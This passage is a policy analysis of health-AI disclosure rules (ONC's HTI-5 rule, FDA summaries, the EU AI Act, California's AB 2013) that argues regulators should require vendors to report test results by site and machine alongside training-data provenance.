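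ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, whereas the proposal would have removed 34, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC kept basic privacy and security requirements that it had planned to drop, but it dropped the model card. Developers no longer have to display training data and provenance, keep the source attributes up to date, or manage the tools' risks, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

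The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the date as 28 December. The disclosure duties therefore still apply in early December 2026, but a hospital signing a contract for next year can't count on them.

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's final reasons for the removal: that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the model cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software.

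The regulation's wording supports those commenters. It required access for "a limited set of identified users", which fits a small group such as a procurement committee better than all the doctors on a ward. These users could also edit the attributes and add new ones, so a hospital could have used the card to record its own test results.

The lack of evidence that the cards helped is a better argument for removing the requirement, though not a strong one. ONC proposed the removal before the requirement had been in force for a full year, and hospitals did not have to publish what they did with the cards. HTI-1 also never required a local test, so it is unsurprising that few came to light. Still, most of the training-data items on the cards would have been poor predictors of failure.

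Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule to cover them. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole of HTI-5, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

### What the FDA publishes about medical devices

Manufacturers of AI products that count as medical devices, including most of those in the imaging studies, send the FDA a detailed file. A hospital normally sees only the product's labelling and a public summary. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, and it includes a sample model card for the labelling. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final.

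The public summaries of FDA-reviewed AI devices have given little detail. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored about 1,000 of them on 17 items, and the average score was 3.3. Only about 7% gave the source of the training data, and roughly a quarter described the demographics of the data. An earlier review of 692 devices, by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), found that 3.6% of summaries reported race or ethnicity.

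These counts cover only the public summaries. A manufacturer that left its training sites out of the summary may have listed them in the confidential file it submitted to the FDA, so a document listing them may already exist when a hospital asks.

STANDING Together, a set of 29 voluntary recommendations published in 2024 to reduce bias in health data, is more extensive. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to it. It recommends that dataset creators document who is in the data, who is missing and how they collected it, and that developers who use the data check performance across groups.

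Checking a model's performance is more useful to a deployer than documentation of its training data, because a group's share of that data is a poor guide to how well the model works for that group. The documentation can still help a hospital choose which patients to test the product on first.

### European duties for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope without being technically detailed, and should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights.

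The European Commission's July 2025 template follows that purpose. Providers list the large public datasets they used and say whether they also used licensed, user or synthetic data. For text and images collected from the web, they name the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. They give the size of the training data only in broad ranges.

A newspaper can use the list of domains to see whether a provider copied its site. The summary is meant for this kind of check, not for helping a bank predict a model's errors. The template does not require providers to report how much text they used on each topic in each language, so the clinic in Tanzania that wanted a model for medical questions in Swahili still couldn't compare two vendors. A summary also describes the original model and may omit the data another company used to fine-tune it.

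In the template, providers that trained on synthetic data are asked to name the general-purpose models that generated it. A deployer can use those names to check whether the provider's model shares a base model with any of them, since the risk of subliminal learning is greatest when it does.

Providers must also give technical documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. Annex XII of the Act requires the documentation to cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated that data. An organisation that only uses a finished product has no direct right to the documentation and would have to get it from the company that built the product.

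### European duties for high-risk systems

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, are closer to what a hospital needs. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which customers will use the system. It does not entitle the hospital to see the data.

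Under Article 13, the instructions for use given to the deployer must state the level of accuracy to which the provider tested the system and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and give relevant information about the training, validation and test data. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the provider a good deal of choice, and the article does not mention results by site or by machine.

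The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A European hospital should check the date in the current text of the Act before relying on Article 13 in a negotiation.

### California's law and the companies' own disclosures

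California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, when the data were collected, and whether they include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The summaries are for the general public, and many of the required items concern rights.

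The company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would unconstitutionally expose trade secrets and compel speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

A developer can easily satisfy AB 2013's items in a few sentences. For example, "Publicly available web pages, collected from 2019 to the present" gives a source and a period, but it could describe models with very different knowledge. Even an exact end date only roughly predicts which facts a model will lack, because measured cutoffs have differed from stated ones by several months.

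Companies decide what to disclose beyond these legal minimums. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average was about 41 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though the two are hard to compare because the indicators changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index measures openness, so a high score is not evidence that a model performs well on unfamiliar inputs.

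### Each disclosure item and what it predicts

The table compares these rules with the evidence on what predicts failure. The FDA draft and STANDING Together are recommendations, and the HTI-1 requirements listed lapse on 28 December 2026. "EU summary" means the public summary for general-purpose models.

| Disclosure item | Who asks for it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Number or names of training sites | FDA draft, STANDING Together (as data sources) | The number predicts almost nothing; similarity to the deployer's site is a weak guide |
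| Cases by site and diagnosis | No binding rule | The AUC available from recognising the site, but not whether the model does so |
| Makes of equipment | FDA draft | Likely trouble if the deployer's make is missing; little if it is listed |
| Machine models, software versions and settings | No binding rule | Which machines may need a new threshold |
| Data used to set the threshold | No binding rule | Too many or too few flags, if the machines or patients differ |
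| Patient demographics | HTI-1, FDA draft, STANDING Together | Worse results for patients of a kind absent from training, such as small children; otherwise little |
| Disease frequency and labelling rules | AB 2013 (types of label only) | How often a positive result is right, if sensitivity and specificity carry over |
| Internal test results | HTI-1 | Large differences between models, but not shortcuts |
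| External test results | HTI-1, unless "not available" | Whether the model can work elsewhere, on average |
| Results by site and machine | No binding rule | Failures at similar sites and on the same machines |
| Names of datasets or web domains | EU summary, AB 2013 | Whether a kind of material is present, but not how well the model learned it |
| Dates of the data | EU summary, AB 2013 | Roughly which recent facts are missing |
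| Text by language and topic together | No binding rule | Probably gaps in knowledge, though nobody has tested such a table |
| Models that wrote the training examples | EU summary | Whether hidden traits could transfer, but not which ones |

Rules most often require names and totals, which are among the weakest predictors of failure. A vendor could comply fully with every binding rule in the table and still not reveal that all its positive cases came from one hospital, or that it set its threshold on machines the deployer doesn't own, so vendors' refusal to disclose more is not the main reason deployers lack better predictors.

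Several of the missing items are cross-tabulations, which count cases by two or more properties at once. A vendor that has recorded each property can produce them with little extra work, because the totals and the combined counts come from the same records. Processing settings are harder to compile, as the British mammography audit showed.

### Requiring test results instead

Regulators could require vendors to test the product and report the results instead of describing the training data. For each test site, machine model and software version, a vendor would report the number of positive and negative cases, the AUC, and the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold set in the shipped product.

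The best argument for testing is underspecification, meaning that models trained on the same data can behave differently on unfamiliar data. A test measures the model the hospital will receive, not just the data behind it, and it requires no theory about why a model fails.

Published results can also mislead, because the vendor chooses what to publish. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.85 at every hospital, and the measured figures vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04. A vendor that tests at ten hospitals and publishes the best five would report an average of about 0.88, even though each figure was accurately reported. To prevent this, a rule would have to make vendors register their tests in advance and report all of them.

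A rule could instead give the deployer access for testing. Before buying, a hospital would run the product on its own stored images and compare the results with the diagnoses it already has. The vendor could not pick the test set, and the images would come from the machines the hospital uses. The trials in Grampian and St. Gallen worked much like this, and both exposed threshold problems that no one could have measured from a list of manufacturers.

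Medicare's WISeR programme shows why it is also useful to record results after deployment. In this six-state pilot, AI companies help decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance. Using records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests and that the total rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). No account of the system's training data could have supplied this figure, though it isn't an error rate, because the system may be meant to pass doubtful requests to people.

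### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Vendors object that their choice of data is a trade secret. The objection has some force against disclosing a full list of sources, since a competitor could copy it. It is much weaker against disclosing test results, which show how well a product works but very little about how the vendor made it. It is also weak against disclosing counts by site and diagnosis. Calculating a shortcut's value requires only the counts, so a vendor can call its sources "Hospital A" and "Hospital B".

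Patient privacy is a more serious problem for detailed tables. If a table shows one positive case from a small hospital in a particular month, someone who knows the patient might recognise them. Vendors can merge or leave out small cells, usually without losing much information that the deployer needs. For example, in the pneumonia data from Zech and colleagues, leaving out Indiana hardly changes the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone. For rare diseases, more useful information is lost because nearly every cell is small.

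Vendors can regroup results they already have cheaply, but new external tests are expensive, especially for a small company. If only large vendors could afford the tests, a rule requiring them might leave hospitals with fewer products to choose from.

Without a rule, though, each hospital has to run a similar test itself or go without. Where many hospitals use the same machine and software, it is cheaper for the vendor to test that combination once and publish the result. A local test would then only need to check what is particular to the hospital.

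### Why test results still need provenance

A hospital can't tell whether a test was external unless it knows where the training data came from. A vendor might report a high AUC on a public collection of X-rays that it had also used for training, and the score would look the same as one from an external test. General-purpose models have the same problem when benchmark questions appear in their training text.

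Test results also cover only the conditions that existed when the vendor ran the test. After a software update, results for the new version may not exist for months. But if the hospital has a list of the software versions in the training and threshold-setting data, it can see immediately that the new version isn't among them.

Provenance also helps in investigating failures, and some readers of these documents aren't interested in accuracy. A table of AUCs doesn't help a photographer find out whether a company used her pictures, or a patient find out whether it used a scan they never agreed to share.

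A disclosure rule written for deployers should put test results first, while still requiring disclosure of training data. It should require vendors to report results by site, machine and software version, at the threshold the product ships with, along with the counts by site and diagnosis needed to judge those results. It should no longer let vendors write "not available" beside external testing for a product that affects patients' care. Site names could stay confidential if an auditor could confirm that no test site was also a training site.

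American hospitals will have to get most of this by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to demand them again with every update. That is sensible, but the old list omits counts, versions and threshold data, so a hospital should add them. A large hospital system can probably insist on such terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, which is a good reason to set the minimum by regulation.
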